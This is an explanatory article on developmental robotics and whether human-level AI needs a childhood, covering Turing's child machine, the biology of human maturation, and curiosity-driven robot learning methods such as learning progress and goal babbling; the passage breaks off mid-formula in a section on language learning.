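# Developmental robotics and whether human-level AI needs a period of maturation and nurture

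## What is developmental robotics, and what does it claim?

Developmental robotics is the study of robots that acquire skills cumulatively through exploration, growth and social interaction, much as human infants do. A developmental robot starts with a body, senses and a general ability to learn, but without the skills its owner will eventually want. Advocates recommend this as a way to build robots, and some also hold that a machine can reach adult human intelligence only by growing up. If they are right, human-level artificial intelligence (AI) needs something like a childhood, perhaps one as long as a human's.

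### Turing's child machine

The proposal is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid the theoretical foundations of computing in 1936, wrote *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) mainly to defend the possibility of thinking machines. Near the end, he considered how to build one, starting with how much work it would take to program an adult mind directly. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to keep up a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that pace for fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Turing wanted a quicker method.

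Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. If the state at birth is simple enough, a programmer can write it, and education can develop it into an adult mind. Turing hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He did not expect the first attempt to work. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Turing compared this with evolution, but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter can trace the cause of a weakness instead of waiting for a helpful mutation. He assumed as a first approximation, without giving an argument, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

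Turing cared less about the body than many of his successors did. He thought the child machine could do without legs and possibly without eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as proof that education needs only some means of two-way communication. Proudfoot (2017) recounts in *Child machines* that in 1948 Turing had imagined a robot with television cameras, microphones and wheels that would roam the countryside finding things out for itself. He called this probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine but rejected it as "too slow and impracticable". His one attempt at teaching a machine also disappointed him. Without a suitable computer, he worked on paper, training a simple machine with "pleasure" and "pain" signals, and found that it learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

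### From hand-coded knowledge to robots that grow up

For decades most AI researchers wrote knowledge and rules into their programs by hand, which Turing had hoped to avoid. The most thorough trial of that method is Cyc, a project to set down human common sense as logical statements. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Cyc's founder Douglas Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, puts the labour at four decades and 2,000 person-years, two-thirds of what Turing estimated for an entire adult mind. In that time the team entered tens of millions of assertions and rules. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), from the American defence research agency DARPA, calls the effort impressive but concludes that Cyc never became a generally useful common-sense service. Its logic was brittle because a question in ordinary language never quite matches the precise symbols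 in the knowledge base, and people have to tailor the general concepts to every new application.

The failure makes Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years look far too low. He counted the time needed to write the program but not the time needed to discover what to write. Still, one failure, even an expensive one, does not prove that nobody can program an adult mind by hand.

Dissatisfaction of this kind led to developmental robotics. *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003) traces the field to researchers who rejected the picture of the mind as a computer program that reasons with internal symbols and uses the body only to carry out commands. They stressed embodiment, the idea that thinking depends on having a particular body and acting with it in the real world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a simple robot can behave sensibly without a detailed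 internal model of its surroundings because it can always look again. His group later built Cog, a humanoid head and torso with arms and cameras, which many people helped train to reach for objects and play with toys. In Genoa, Giulio Sandini's group built a robot called Babybot and called its approach "developmental engineering".

The boldest statement of the programme came out of an April 2000 workshop at Michigan State University, attended by about thirty neuroscientists, psychologists and roboticists. Afterwards, *Computational Autonomous Mental Development* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2000) asked American funding agencies for $70 million over five years. In January 2001, Weng, McClelland and colleagues made the case in *Science*, in an article titled *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*. They wrote that engineers normally begin with a task, decide how a machine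 should represent it and write a program for it. If the machine learns at all, it only tunes numbers inside a scheme the engineer fixed. A developmental engineer would instead design a body and a general "developmental program" without knowing what tasks the robot would face. Once the robot was switched on, people would "raise" it by interacting with it in real time over a long period from "infancy" to "adulthood". Simple skills come first because complex ones depend on them. For example, a robot that has not learned to hold a pen cannot learn to write. Their prototype, SAIL, had a human "robot-sitter" who let it explore and pressed a "good" or a "bad" button.

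Weng and colleagues drew encouragement from an experiment in which neuroscientists connected the optic nerves of young ferrets to the brain's hearing pathway. The auditory cortex gradually organised itself much as visual cortex normally does, and the ferrets learned to perform visual tasks with it. If one procedure can learn from both light and sound, an engineer only has to find that procedure, which ought to be simpler than the world it learns about. The experiment is decent evidence that cortex is a general learner, but it doesn't show whether a general learner has to grow or have a teacher.

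The surveys that followed made more modest claims. Lungarella and colleagues offered development to engineers as a "design alternative", and gave the field a second aim besides better robots, which was to test theories about infants by building them into machines. Asada, Hosoda and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Developmental Robotics*, described a simulation with that second aim. Two researchers put a model fetus with 19 body segments in a simulated womb, with no built-in coordination between its muscles. Rolling and crawling-like movements emerged anyway, so such patterns need not be inborn. Asada and colleagues made physical embodiment their core idea and divided development into an early phase, in which the infant explores its own body and nearby objects, and a later social phase of shared attention, imitation and speech. Both phases involve scaffolding, meaning help that makes a task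 achievable and that the helper withdraws as skill grows. They also conceded that too little is known about human development to declare a unique solution.

### How machines learn today

While roboticists were raising robots, the rest of AI turned to a different form of learning. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. To train the network, a computer compares the output with the right answer, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts it a little in that direction. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times, on one set of examples after another.

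Developers train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a word across a huge body of text, and picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it further on smaller, selected sets of material, such as examples of good answers or people's ratings of its replies. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) contrast this sequence with Turing's picture of an educated child, because the model acquires its abilities first and developers shape most of its conduct afterwards. They discuss a recent proposal called "model raising", which resembles the education Turing described but without a robot, and would build values, social interaction and a graded order of material into the training text from the start. Turing's question also still prompts technical work. *Learning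 to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, opens with it and proposes a way to train systems to infer explanations as a child does, rather than only predict what comes next.

Reinforcement learning gives the learner less information. The learner tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before a high one. Turing described this principle in 1950 and recognized its weakness, which is that a teacher who communicates only through rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number of them given. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. A language model in pretraining avoids this problem because every word of the text serves as a correction, but a robot that depends on a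 "good" and a "bad" button still faces it. This helps explain the field's interest in curiosity and other rewards that a learner can generate for itself.

Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter for each word fragment the model reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads ten trillion fragments therefore uses about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This total doesn't determine how long training takes, since the same run might last a month or a decade depending on how many chips share it.

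Pretraining would not count as development by the standards Weng and colleagues set in their 2000 white paper. They wrote that a neural network that accepts only data people have edited in advance "does not develop its mind", even if it learns step by step. They wanted the learner's own actions to determine what it senses next. Pretraining does roughly what they warned against, on a scale nobody foresaw at the time, so its successes and failures are direct evidence about their thesis.

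### Four claims that often travel together

Writers on machine childhood tend to assert several things at once. It helps to number them.

1. **Learning.** A machine has to learn adult competence; engineers cannot program it in.
2. **Maturation.** The learner itself has to change on a schedule, in its body, senses, memory or learning rate, as distinct from what it learns.
3. **Nurture.** Others have to care for the learner, teach it and give it a protected environment while it is immature.
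4. **Duration.** The process takes years.

Turing relied on learning and nurture and guessed at how long they would take, but he left out maturation. He compared a child's brain to a notebook, which fills up without growing. Weng and colleagues insisted on learning and on people to raise the robot, and expected a long upbringing. Their stages were mostly an order in which to acquire skills, which is closer to a curriculum, a deliberate ordering of training material, than to a change in the learner. Lungarella and colleagues did address maturation. They reported the hypothesis that a newborn's blurred sight and weak muscles are an advantage because they shield it from more information than it could handle. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also treats development as more than sorting examples by difficulty, since the learner's body, reachable goals and social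 relations can all change.

The claim that gradual development helps a machine learn is also weaker than the claim that it is necessary. Evidence that robots learn somewhat faster when their joints come into use one after another would support Lungarella and colleagues, who claimed little more than that. It would not show that a machine with all its joints free from the start can never learn the same skills.

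Each of the four claims can be true without the others. If a network of fixed size learned everything it needed from a stored library in a month, with nobody tending it, only the first claim would hold. A moth has to pass through its stages before it can fly, but it doesn't need to learn how, so maturation does not imply learning. A machine whose body and learning rule never change might still need a teacher to make progress. Cyc took four decades to build, with no period resembling a childhood.

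Duration needs the most care, because "years" can mean years of experience for the learner (subjective time) or years on the calendar for the people training it (wall-clock time). Turing remarked that the parts of computers already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. A machine that lived through twenty years of experience at that rate would be grown up in just over a week. It could not keep up that rate if it had to wait for a real cup to fall or for a human teacher to finish a sentence. The fourth claim therefore depends on the third, because one learner's years of experience take years on the calendar if only people can nurture it, and only face to face. Simulated worlds, machine teachers, or many robots that pool what they learn could each provide that experience in less calendar time.

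In their white paper, Weng and colleagues foresaw people downloading the software "brain" of a robot at any mental age and running it on millions of other computers. On that plan, only the first machine would need a childhood, however long it lasted.

### What "human-level" has to include

Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". A human-equivalent system, in the full sense, is a broader target. It can do and learn what a competent adult can, including physical tasks such as carrying a toddler downstairs, mending a tap and learning a new manual trade.

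The difference matters because the two kinds of competence draw on different training material. People have left an immense written record of their intellectual work, which a computer can process as fast as its chips allow, but no comparable record of movement. A video of someone opening a jar doesn't record the force in the fingers or the commands that produced it. *Physical AI* argues more generally that an observation paired with the robot's own command, its sense of its own posture and the result contains information that passive video lacks. A robot can gather such records by acting in real time, or by practising in a simulator that may model friction and contact incorrectly. A long upbringing could therefore be necessary for learning plumbing even if it isn't for learning mathematics.

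## Why do humans take so long to grow up?

Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, while human children take at least fifteen years to do so, even in foraging societies. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), by the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, makes this comparison and argues that the extra years serve learning. Other researchers point to the width of the birth canal, the limits of a mother's metabolism or the energy a large brain needs. The disagreement matters for robotics because a robot might share a child's need to explore, but the limits of pregnancy and birth would not apply to it.

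### How the brain grows

The human brain does most of its growing after birth. Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023) compared 140 mammal species in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*. A newborn human's brain is slightly less than 25% of its adult size, the lowest share of any primate in the sample. Other estimates range from 20% to 30%, compared with 35% to 40% for chimpanzees.

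The human brain reaches its full size before its wiring matures. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, a study of children's brain metabolism, reports that the brain reaches adult volume at about age six. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, are densest at two to three years, and the brain then prunes many of them. Myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds signals along nerve fibres, forms rapidly until about age ten. Gómez-Robles and colleagues note that it keeps forming into early adulthood, and for longer than in chimpanzees.

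All this takes a lot of energy. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At its peak in childhood, the brain's consumption equals 66% of the energy the body uses at rest and 43% of its daily energy needs. An adult's brain takes 20–25% of resting energy and most other mammals' brains take 3–4%, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The same article cites an older estimate of 87% for newborns and 44% for five-year-olds, so the exact shares are uncertain, but by either estimate a young child's brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy than an adult's.

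The brain's total demand for fuel peaks at around age four or five, when the brain has almost finished growing. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* therefore links the peak to the density of synapses rather than to growth. On this view, most of the fuel goes into running an unusually dense network.

### Helpless and independent newborns

Biologists call a species altricial if its young are born helpless, typically in large litters after a short pregnancy, with closed eyes and ears and naked skin. Precocial species have a few well-developed young after a long pregnancy, and the young can soon move about on their own. Horses and chickens can walk on the day they are born or hatch. Humans fit neither description well, since a human baby usually arrives alone, after a long pregnancy and with working senses, but can't move about on its own.

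Human babies may be less premature than textbook accounts often suggest. Gómez-Robles and colleagues tested this with an existing model of brain development in 18 mammal species. They used the brain size and length of pregnancy of each human ancestor to estimate when 215 events in brain development would have happened. Only 13 moved from before birth to after it during human evolution, and nearly all of those were the start of myelin formation in some part of the brain. Humans would need a pregnancy of about 10.7 months to be born at the same stage of brain development as other great apes, much less than the 21 months that writers on the subject often quote. Newborn chimpanzees also differed from newborn humans on only one of 25 standard behavioural measures, muscle tone.

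A human newborn's brain is such a small fraction of its adult size mainly because the adult brain is so large, and a larger brain takes longer to grow. Helplessness at birth and slow growth afterwards are therefore separate facts. Explaining why babies are not born later might account for a few months of dependence, but not for most of the next fifteen years.

### Limits set by birth and food

The traditional explanation for early birth is the "obstetrical dilemma". Walking upright restricted the shape of the pelvis while brains were getting larger, so babies had to be born before their heads grew too big to pass through. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth doubts that the pelvis is the main limit. In *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain* (2016), she points out that, after humans, chimpanzees are born with the smallest share of their adult brain size of any primate, even though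 a newborn chimpanzee's head is much smaller than the birth canal. She favors an explanation based on energy, in which a pregnant woman's metabolism rises to the highest rate she can sustain and she gives birth just before the fetus would need more.

After birth, food replaces the mother's metabolism as the limit. Kuzawa and colleagues found that the body grows most slowly when the brain's demand for glucose is highest, and that growth speeds up again as the demand falls towards puberty. William Leonard, a co-author, said in Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) that humans evolved slow growth to free fuel for the brain. This is a good explanation of why a seven-year-old is small, but not of why the brain needs so much energy for so long, which learning might help explain.

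### Helpless infants and clever parents

Piantadosi and Kidd, two cognitive scientists, proposed that helpless infants helped to produce human intelligence in the first place. According to their *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (2016), large-brained babies have to be born early and are therefore helpless. Only intelligent parents can keep them alive, which favours even larger brains and even earlier births. Their model has three equations:

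g(x, R) = R × exp(−b × exp(−c × x))

P(survives birth) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V − g(T, R))))

P(survives childhood) = exp(−γ × M / I)

The first formula gives the radius of a child's head x months after conception, where R is the adult radius. The constants b and c come from measurements of newborns. In the second formula, T is the age at birth and V is the size of the largest head that can pass easily, set at 5.48 cm. The chance of surviving birth is one half when the head is that size, and falls as the head gets bigger. In the third formula, M is the time from birth to maturity, I is the parents' intelligence and γ sets the general level of danger. Doubling the parents' intelligence therefore helps a child as much as halving the time it takes to mature.

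Under these formulas, a larger brain both harms and helps a child's chances of survival. A head that will reach an adult radius of 10 cm hits the 5.48 cm limit more than three weeks earlier than one that will reach 8.4 cm, a typical human size. The baby with the larger head has to be born sooner and spend longer in danger, but probably has cleverer parents. Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations to see which effect was stronger. Populations that started with late births and small brains drifted towards later births and smaller brains, while those that started with early enough births and large enough brains ran away towards earlier births and larger brains.

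To test the idea on real animals, Piantadosi and Kidd compared 23 groups of closely related primates, leaving out humans. Groups that weaned their young later tended to score higher on a combined measure of intelligence. The rank correlation was 0.62, meaning the two rankings put about four in five pairs of groups in the same order. The relationship mostly held when they controlled for brain size, body size and shared ancestry. Dunsworth objects that humans, the species the theory is meant to explain, break the pattern. In traditional societies, mothers wean children at two and a half to three years, which is early for an ape of human size, and adults feed them for years afterward. She also notes that nobody has tested whether human parenting demands special intelligence. Piantadosi and Kidd call their own theory tentative and say that the simulation's results depend on its settings.

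Even if Piantadosi and Kidd are right, their theory gives no reason to raise a machine. The infant in their model doesn't learn anything. Its immaturity only puts it in danger, and its parents need intelligence to manage that danger. The cycle also depends on live birth, which Piantadosi and Kidd use to explain why no egg-laying animal became as intelligent as humans.

### Childhood as protected exploration

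According to several other theories, children put the time to use. Some anthropologists argue that hunting and foraging take years to learn. *A model for brain life history evolution* supports them with a model in which individuals need skill to feed themselves and must spend energy on their brains to gain and keep it. When food is hard to get without great skill, individuals in the model grow through the main stages of a human life and, as adults, have brains and bodies about as large as those of ancient humans. The model includes no social competition or accumulated culture.

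Gopnik's own theory concerns how children learn, as well as how much. It starts from the explore–exploit dilemma. A diner, for example, can return to a reliable restaurant or try an unknown one, which may be worse but will teach the diner something. Exploring is usually most useful at the start, when the learner knows little and has a long time left to use what it learns.

Simulated annealing, a standard search method in computing, follows the same order. The program starts with one solution and repeatedly tries random changes. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a change that makes the solution worse by an amount Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The number T, called the temperature, starts high and gradually falls. If Δ is 5, the program accepts 61% of such changes when T is 10, and fewer than 1% when T is 1. It therefore searches widely at first, so it can escape from a solution that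 is better than similar ones but far from the best. Later it makes small improvements.

Gopnik proposes that childhood is the hot phase and adulthood the cool one. Young children are impulsive, distractible and bad at planning, which makes them poor at getting things done but may help them come across unlikely ideas. Adults feed and protect them, so their failures do little harm. Honeybees divide exploration and work between individuals, with some scouting while others work. In humans, the same individual explores as a child and benefits as an adult, so nobody free-rides on someone else's exploration.

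Other animals fit the theory reasonably well. Young spotted hyenas try a wider variety of actions on a puzzle box than adults do. Young rats are more likely to approach a cue that leads to a shock than an uninformative one, especially if their mother is there, while adult rats do the opposite. Cabbage white butterflies that rely more on learning develop more slowly and have fewer young. Across many kinds of animal, a longer immaturity goes with a larger brain and more learning, but that correlation can't show which came first. As Gopnik acknowledges, a large brain may simply take a long time to build, and learning may fill the time.

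### What children find out and adults miss

Direct comparisons of children and adults are better evidence. Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, gave both groups a game in which caution leads to a false belief. Players saw sixteen blocks one at a time, each with spots or stripes in black or white, and chose whether to put each on a machine. Three of the four types won a star, or a sticker for the children, and the fourth lost two. A player who left a block off the machine gained and lost nothing, and did not find out what it would have done.

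Suppose that only the white striped blocks lose. A player who tries one may conclude that all white blocks lose and avoid them. The player will then never try a white spotted block, and so will never discover the mistake. Of 42 adults, 69% ended up with a simple, false rule like this, based on colour or pattern alone, and 10% found the true rule. Of 64 children aged four to seven, 70% found the true rule. Across the game, the children tried 84% of the winning blocks and the adults 59%.

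The comparison somewhat overstates the children's advantage, because Liquin and Gopnik excluded 31 other children whose final answers contradicted what they had seen during the game. Those 31 must have failed to find the true rule, since answers that followed it would have matched the evidence. Counting them lowers the children's success rate to about 47%, still far above the adults' 10%. The children also played in person, with objects sorted in front of them as a reminder, while the adults played online. In a third experiment, which used the same procedure and exclusion rules for both ages, children again explored more and learned the rule better than adults.

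In the third experiment, children and adults both expected a block similar to a losing one to lose, but the children were more willing to try it anyway. In a fourth experiment, adults who saw the kind of evidence children had collected learned as children did, and children who saw the adults' evidence learned as adults did. The children's advantage therefore came from what they were willing to try, not from drawing better conclusions. A programmer could give a machine the same advantage by setting it to take more risks.

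Exploring lost the children some rewards. They finished with an average of 9.41 stickers and the adults with 9.64 stars, while a player who knew the true rule from the start would have finished with 16. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children's Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI* describes a search game at a Berlin museum in which players had 25 clicks to find rewards on a grid. Children tried more different squares, but adults scored higher. Broad exploration helps most when the obvious answer is wrong and the learner will have time to use the right one.

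Gopnik reports that adolescents were more willing than younger schoolchildren or adults to accept an unusual explanation of other people's behaviour, but they were already as conservative as adults about how a machine worked. This pattern is hard to explain if exploration depends on a single temperature that falls steadily from birth.

### Infancy as pretraining

The neuroscientists Rhodri Cusack and Christine Charvet and the AI researcher Marc'Aurelio Ranzato theorize that a baby's helpless first year is like pretraining, when an AI model has no useful task to perform either. A baby that spent its first months mastering one narrow skill might learn other skills more slowly later. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Babies use 'helpless' infant period to learn powerful foundation models* (2024), brain imaging shows that many of an infant's sensory systems already work, so an immature brain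 can't be the reason babies are helpless.

Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, reply that babies act with a purpose from the beginning, rather than absorbing patterns first and acting on them later. Between two and five months, infants begin making sounds to get a response from adults. By three months, their own experience of handling things changes what they expect other people to do. They also argue that if a longer helpless period produced better general knowledge, babies who walked early should be at a disadvantage later, yet early walkers tend to talk early too. This argument is weaker than it looks, since some babies may just develop faster in every way. But the evidence of early purposeful action is hard to reconcile with a stage of pure observation.

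The comparison with pretraining also counts against the idea that a machine needs to be immature. A language model has its full size and structure from the start of pretraining. It is useless for practical work at that stage only because its training isn't finished, and the company that owns it can wait.

### Which reasons apply to a machine

Most of the biological reasons for a long childhood don't apply to robots. A robot has no birth canal to pass through and no mother whose metabolism limits its size, and its body can be full-sized from the start. A child's body has to grow slowly because the brain uses so much of a limited food supply, whereas a developer with more electricity and chips can usually train a system faster.

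Any learner that faces many possibilities and can't tell in advance which are worth trying needs to explore before settling down, but it doesn't need a childhood to do so. An annealing program goes from hot to cold in a single run, perhaps within seconds, and can start again for the next problem. A human can't reset so easily, which may be one reason people are most open to new ideas when young. Many animals have critical periods, when certain experiences have effects that later experience can't fully produce. Gopnik compares human childhood to a very long and general critical period.

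A machine also needs somewhere to learn where its mistakes do little harm. Parents provide this for a child, and a simulator or a padded laboratory might provide it for a robot. A robot would still need this protection even if every other reason for a long childhood turned out to apply only to living things.

How much a robot should learn for itself depends on where it will work. Chickens hatch with elaborate but narrow evolved abilities, and Gopnik argues that this suits a predictable environment, while long exploration suits a varied one. In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005), the computer scientist Aaron Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell applied the same range of possibilities to engineering. They suggested that it could help clarify the old argument over whether a robot needs knowledge at "birth" or only a powerful way of learning. Animals succeed with many combinations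 of the two. A designer could likewise build in a robot's vision but let it learn to use its hands, much as a human baby can see long before it can use a spoon. A robot that moves identical boxes around one warehouse could start work almost as ready as a chick, but one that cooks in strangers' kitchens would have much more to learn after it was switched on.

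## How can a robot choose what to learn next?

A robot that learns most of its skills after it starts running has to keep deciding what to try next. It can move at random, pick a goal and try to reach it, or look for the activity from which it is currently learning the most. Developmental roboticists have built robots that do each of these.

### Babbling with an arm

The simplest method is motor babbling. The robot sends random commands to its motors and records what happens, much as a baby makes random sounds and hears the results. A robot arm that babbles for a while collects many pairs of joint angles and hand positions. It can use these pairs to learn a forward model, which predicts where the hand will end up for any set of joint angles. A forward model is a simple kind of world model, meaning a learned model that predicts how things change, including in response to the learner's actions.

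A robot can learn to control a simple arm by moving it at random, but a complicated body has too many postures to try. If each joint has ten distinguishable positions, an arm with two joints has 100 postures and an arm with ten joints has ten billion. Trying all ten billion at one per second would take more than 300 years. Rolf and Steil point out in *Goal Babbling* that the human body has more than 600 skeletal muscles.

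A forward model also works in the wrong direction for picking up a cup. It predicts where given joint angles will put the hand, but the robot knows where its hand should go and needs to find the joint angles. Usually several sets of angles will work. A person can often touch the same spot with the elbow bent either way, and so can a two-joint arm that moves in a plane. If a learner averages the two solutions, the elbow comes out straight and the hand overshoots the target.

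Rolf, Steil and Gienger (2010), in *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics*, had the robot practise reaching from the start:

1. The robot picks a target and a path for its hand to follow.
2. It uses its current guess, however poor, to choose joint angles for each point on the path.
3. It moves and records where the hand really goes.
4. It stores those joint angles as a correct answer for the place the hand reached, even if that was not the target.
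5. It updates its guess and tries again.

Every miss is therefore a correct example of how to reach somewhere else. The robot also ignores most of the ten billion postures, because it needs only one good posture for each place. This is closer to the purposeful early behaviour that Zettersten and colleagues describe in babies than to random flailing. But the robot still needs a way to choose its targets, because picking them at random may waste time on places it can't reach.

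### Why surprise is a bad reward

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, argue that having an engineer choose the goals and write a reward for each won't work for a robot that should learn thousands of tasks. Somebody would have to design thousands of rewards, along with easier versions of every task, and engineers often guess wrongly about what a robot will find easy. Infants manage without such a plan, and will often ignore a toy an adult has picked out and play with a bunch of keys instead.

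The alternative is intrinsic motivation, a reward that the learner generates for itself. Psychologists had long argued that people enjoy activities of moderate novelty or difficulty, but roboticists needed a measure that a computer could calculate. Several early systems used prediction error, on the assumption that a robot has most to learn where its predictions are worst. The robot predicts the result of each possible action, estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be, and chooses the action with the largest expected error.

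The strategy of seeking high prediction error fails because some things stay unpredictable however long the robot studies them. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that drives fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the wall and the robot's own body. The robot's error stays high, so it keeps hitting the wall. Random flicker on a screen would hold its attention too.

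Suppose a robot can do three things. When it drives into the wall, its average error stays at 0.8. When it turns its head, a skill it has mastered, the error stays at 0.05. When it pushes a ball, the error has recently fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. A robot that seeks high error would choose driving into the wall, and one that seeks low error would choose turning its head. But the robot is learning only from pushing the ball, because that is the only activity in which its error is falling.

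One obvious fix, rewarding the robot whenever its error is lower than it was a moment ago, encourages it to keep jumping between activities, as Oudeyer and colleagues note. For example, if the robot stops hitting the wall and starts turning its head, its error drops from 0.8 to 0.05, and it earns a reward of 0.75 without having learned anything.

### Rewarding progress

Their solution was to compare errors only within the same kind of activity. They called the method Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, and the quantity it rewards is learning progress, the rate at which the errors on an activity are falling. It works as follows:

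1. **Split experience into regions.** The robot starts with a single region that holds all its experience. When a region contains too many examples, the program cuts it in two at some value of one sensor reading or motor setting. It picks the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
2. **Predict separately in each region.** Every region has its own predictor. In the experiments, this simply looked up the most similar past case and predicted the same result.
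3. **Keep a list of errors.** After each action, the robot adds its squared prediction error to the list for that region.
4. **Measure progress.** The program averages roughly the last 25 errors in the region, and does the same for a window that ended about 15 examples earlier. Then

   learning progress = mean error in the earlier window − mean error in the recent window

5. **Act.** The robot lists some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the action whose region has the highest progress. Some of the time, typically 35%, it acts at random instead.

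For the three activities, the calculation gives:

| Activity | Earlier mean error | Recent mean error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into the wall (noise) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Turning the head (mastered) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pushing the ball (learnable) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The robot pushes the ball. If its random actions are spread evenly over the three activities, it spends about 77% of its time on the ball and 12% on each of the others. Once its error on the ball stops falling, its progress there drops to zero and it moves on. The robot needs random actions because its measured progress in an activity can only change if it sometimes tries that activity. It also needs the averaging, since a few lucky predictions about the wall could otherwise look like learning.

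Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy. The robot could make sounds of different pitches and had to predict its distance from the toy. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stand still, so that the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot began by trying everything, then concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict, and then on driving around the stationary toy. It largely avoided making the toy move at random.

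Over 100 repetitions, this robot learned the hardest learnable part about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random. In a typical run, the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions because the curious robot was still working on the easy part.

### A robot dog on a play mat

In the Playground Experiment, reported in the same article, Oudeyer and colleagues ran the method on a real robot. They set an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys, including one it could bite and another it could bash with its leg. Each action took about a second, and each run lasted nearly a day.

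The programmers had built in quite a lot. The robot could turn its head, bash, and crouch to bite, but it couldn't walk. It controlled its movements with five numbers, such as the angle of the head and the strength of the bash. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The toys carried black-and-white tags to make them easy to see. But the robot had to learn which movements affected which sensors, for example that biting has an effect only when there is something to bite, and that it can detect a swinging toy only while facing it.

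In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot's behaviour went through these phases:

1. It did everything at random and rarely touched a toy.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and just looked around.
3. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
4. It bashed in all directions, again without aiming at the right toy.
5. It looked back and forth around one object, which came in and out of view.
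6. It bit the biteable toy, often successfully.
7. It bashed the bashable toy, often successfully.

Nobody had programmed this order. To see how typical it was, Oudeyer and colleagues trained a computer model of the play mat on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran the experiment 200 times in simulation. The robot learned to bite the right toy repeatedly in every run and to bash the right one in 78%. In 34% of the runs it went through a full sequence, looking first and biting and bashing aimlessly before it did so successfully. In most runs it progressed from aimless to successful actions, and in most it focused on biting before bashing, which has one more number to control. In a later version that Oudeyer (2017) describes in *What do we learn about development from baby robots?*, a second robot sat nearby, and the learner often ended up exploring how to get vocal responses from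 it.

The robot went through recognizable stages even though its body, senses and learning rule stayed the same throughout. The order of the stages varied between runs, as it does between children. Oudeyer concludes that such stages can appear without a maturational schedule. So the fact that children develop in stages is not, by itself, evidence that a timetable in the body produces them.

The experiment is more modest as a demonstration of learning. After most of a day, the robot could bite one toy and usually bash another. Its designers had handled the hard problem of vision for it by reducing the camera's picture to a single yes or no. Every toy also returned to rest before the next action, so the robot never had to deal with the lasting effects of what it did. It considered only the progress it expected from its next action, so even if it had been able to walk, it would have had no reason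 to cross the room to a better toy.

The rule also rewards better predictions even when the robot's skills don't improve. For example, a robot can predict perfectly that it will drop a cup and still be unable to hold it. A later system, SAGG-RIAC, therefore combines learning progress with goal babbling. *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (2011) describes how a higher level of the program picks the goals that the robot is getting better at reaching fastest, while a lower level works out how to reach each one. The program scores an attempt by how close the final result came to the goal.

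### Curiosity and the meaning of words

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) tested curiosity on a task that involves language. *Science Advances* published the study, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), in July 2026. It used a simulated robot shaped like a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm with two joints, touch sensors and a camera of only 16 by 16 pixels.

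In each trial, the robot had two objects in front of it and 30 steps to carry out a command such as "push left magenta dumbbell". If it completed some other task by accident, a feedback voice named what it had done. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The robots trained on 60 of them and then had to carry out the other 120, which they could do only if they had learned what the separate words meant.

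The robot's reward had three parts:

reward = task reward + η × information gain + α × randomness of movement

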